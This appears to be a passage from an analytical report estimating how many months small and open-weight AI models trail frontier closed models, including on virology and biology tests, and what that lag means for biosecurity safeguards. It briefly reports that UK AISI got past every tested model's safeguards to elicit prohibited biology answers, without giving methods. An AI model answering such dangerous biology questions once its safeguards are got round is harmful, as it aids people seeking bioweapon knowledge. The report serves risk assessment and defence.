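| Small model | Test | Score | First leading closed model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (July 2025) | Artificial Analysis index | 53 | o3-mini (January 2025) | 6 |
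| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 74% | o1 (December 2024) | 7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | MMLU-Pro | 82% | o1 (December 2024) | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 62% | o1-mini (September 2024) | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 43% | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | MMLU-Pro | 74% | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 15 |

Test settings also affect the estimated lag. OpenAI itself reports a score of 71.5% for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, and using that score would cut the lag on that test from 11 months to 8.

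Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings up to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which the index lists at 35 billion total parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. It is slightly above the limit for a small model, but at 4.25 bits per parameter it would take up about 19 gigabytes and fit on a top-end gaming card. OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher, about 147, ten months earlier, in April 2025.

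Dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress also gives a lag of about ten months. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, the best closed model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6, or 11.7 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. This is only one comparison, and the uncertainty range for Qwen 3.5 Flash's score runs from 141 to 151, but the result fits Epoch's older estimate.

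### Open-weight models of any size

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their size. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it identified the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

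Epoch tested whether a closed model was significantly better by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. An open-weight model could therefore count as matching a closed model that was probably better. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

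Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The 5% rule could shorten that lag by counting the two models as level.

Converting the gap from points into months gives a slightly longer lag. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or about 7 months (6 to 9) at 14 points a year. The estimated lag for the same models is therefore four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

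UK AISI estimated that open models trailed frontier closed models by four to eight months, using data up to the third quarter of 2025. For each frontier closed model, it counted the months until an open model matched or beat it. The lag was four months on the Artificial Analysis index and at most eight on tests from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete on their own. UK AISI suggests the two lags may differ because developers who trail the frontier tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

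Results for particular skills are similar, although none covers biology. In the table below, the cyber tests measure hacking ability, and the furniture test asks models about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

| Test | Evaluator | Date of data or publication | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | UK AISI | third quarter of 2025 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | UK AISI | third quarter of 2025 | at most 8 months |
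| ECI | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Cyber tests | UK AISI | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber tests | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag could be longer than Epoch's estimate of four months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that ratio applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores.

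A short lag can also coexist with a large gap in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index after only 3.4 months. By then, the closed model Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

None of these figures measures how far small models trail. Even if models as large as Kimi K2.6 trail by four months, small ones could trail by a year or more.

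### The four-month figure in biosecurity

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* states that closed models are only around four months ahead of open-weight ones. The paper cites no biology scores for this estimate, and BioTIER cannot be the basis because it measures refusals, not knowledge. Readers could easily mistake the estimate for a measurement of biology knowledge because SecureBio specialises in biological risk.

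SecureBio does not name a source for the four-month figure, but it probably comes from Epoch's general index. Epoch published the same number on 29 May 2026, and it soon reached people who work on biosecurity. Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reported it to readers interested in AI and biology, and noted that it came from a general index with a generous definition of catching up. Whatever the figure's source, there is no good reason to treat four months as the lag in virology, especially for small models.

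### Open-weight models on biology tasks

RAND tested how well seven AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could choose and operate specialist biology tools such as design software and sequence databases. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that frontier models chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed to combine the steps into a complete piece of work. RAND included the open-weight models DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.1 was the most successful.

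That result partly reflects refusals, because Anthropic's models declined most of the tasks. Grok also lost marks through a misunderstanding about computer chips that a human user could have cleared up. The tests cannot be used to calculate a lag, because they compare models at a single point in time and do not show when closed models first reached GLM-5.1's level.

A different biology test gave almost the opposite result. GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, ranked very low on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's set of 129 research problems in computational biology. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed only 28.7% of them. How far open-weight models lag in biology evidently varies a great deal with the task.

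SecureBio's tests allow two rough estimates. On MBCT, Kimi K3 has at least matched the score that GPT-5.5 reached in April 2026.

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 5 points higher on WCB than Kimi K3 later did. Kimi K3 came out after Kimi K2.6, which dates from 20 April 2026, so it trailed by more than four months. But the difference in scores could be due to chance or a difference in grading.

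### The nearest evidence for small models

Estimating the lag directly for virology would require a small model's score on one of these tests and dated frontier scores on the same questions. On WMDP-Bio, there is a gap between the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and o1, but those scores don't show when a frontier model first passed Llama's 72.4%.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, gpt-oss-20b scored slightly above o1 and well below o3. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, so the small model trailed the company's frontier models by four to eight months.

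On HealthBench Consensus, however, gpt-oss-20b scored below o1, so its lag was at least eight months. It also scored below GPT-4o, and if that holds for the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, the lag was at least 15 months. The same model's lag can therefore range from a few months to more than a year, depending on the set of health conversations.

The lag is longer for obscure facts. On Li's probes, Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, still scored more than 25 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released 13 months earlier.

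The mid-size model gpt-oss-120b came out nearly four months after o3 and still scored lower on OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test, so its lag was at least that long. Filtering of its training data may have lengthened the lag. Without such filtering, a small model would probably take longer than a mid-size one to reach the same score, but these results do not show how much longer.

Small models could therefore plausibly trail larger ones in virology by several months to several years. The lag could be as short as several months only if virology troubleshooting depends mostly on general reasoning. Health scores are consistent with that, but the results on obscure facts suggest that small models would take much longer to catch up on questions that depend on rare details.

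### What the three views predict

If knowledge depends on size, small models should trail by years on questions that need rare facts. At the 0.13 points a month that Li measured for models of a fixed size, Gemma 4 31B's successors would need about 16 years to reach Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. They would need six or seven years at the upper end of Li's confidence interval, and would never reach it at the lower end. These projections extend far beyond the three years of data they are based on, but they show how different this lag could be from the general lag.

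If the same view holds for VCT, the lag should grow with the score, because small models could stall on questions that require a rare fact. If a small model were one year behind at a score of 40% and five years behind at 50%, for example, a single lag figure for the whole test would be misleading.

If small models soon catch up, the general lag of 6 to 12 months should hold for virology too. A small model should then have matched o3's 43.8% on VCT between October 2025 and April 2026, and should match GPT-5.5's 52.0% between October 2026 and April 2027. The density law implies a slightly longer lag of about 18 months behind a model with a trillion parameters, which would mean a small model reaches 43.8% in October 2026.

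If training data and access to documents matter most, no single lag applies to all small models. Each model's lag would depend on how much specialist biology its developer included in the training data and on whether the test allowed it to search the literature.

Testing small models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on the same unpublished virology questions would help to separate these predictions. If scores barely rose, that would be evidence that size limits what small models know. If they rose as fast as the frontier models' scores, that would be evidence that small models catch up. Large differences between models of the same size and date would be evidence that training data matters more, provided that the models refused equally often and reasoned equally well.

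### What a short lag would mean for safeguards

SecureBio argues from its four-month figure that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable open-weight models are freely available and answer dangerous questions. In its tests of 52 models, the most cautious closed model refused almost all the high-risk prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI measured a higher refusal rate of 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because it counted a different set of prompts.

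According to UK AISI, the cost of developing a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so more developers can afford to build one. This makes it increasingly difficult to ensure that all of them add safeguards.

On this reading, the lag of large open-weight models matters more than the lag of small ones, because people can rent the hardware to run large models. A long lag for small models would still preserve some control, because companies that rent out chips could check their customers or watch for misuse. That control disappears once a small model has the same knowledge.

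The optimistic view is that the same short lag gives time to prepare. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when malicious users can exploit it in practice. During that time, governments can strengthen rules and society can become more resilient, while people already benefit from legitimate uses.

AI Frontiers similarly argues that limiting access to virology skills lowers the chance of an attack while governments develop rapid-response plans and stockpile protective equipment. It also recommends that laboratories running experiments for remote customers screen for dangerous pathogens.

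The buffer can be longer than the measured lag, because developers know about a new capability before they release the model. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 about two weeks before its release. Holding a model back for longer gives defenders more time, as long as the developer tells them what it has found.

Imperfect safeguards on hosted models can still provide some of this time. UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required has risen. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer prohibited biology questions, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Such safeguards reduce the number of people who can obtain the information, even though they don't stop a determined expert.

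How long a lag defenders need depends on what they want to do with it. According to AI Frontiers, designing, testing and installing filters for dangerous questions can take months, so a four-month lag might be barely enough. Stockpiling protective equipment would probably take longer, and defenders could do much more of it with a lag of several years.

Defenders' time to prepare starts when a model first reaches a worrying level of knowledge, even if newer models have since surpassed it. AI Frontiers argued in April 2025 that models had already reached that level in virology, when o3 outscored 95% of experts. If small models trail by 6 to 12 months in virology, as they do on general tests, they had caught up with o3 by April 2026. If a lack of rare facts holds them back for years, defenders still have time before a model with o3's knowledge of virology can run on a home computer, although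 people who can rent the hardware may already be able to get that knowledge from large open-weight models.
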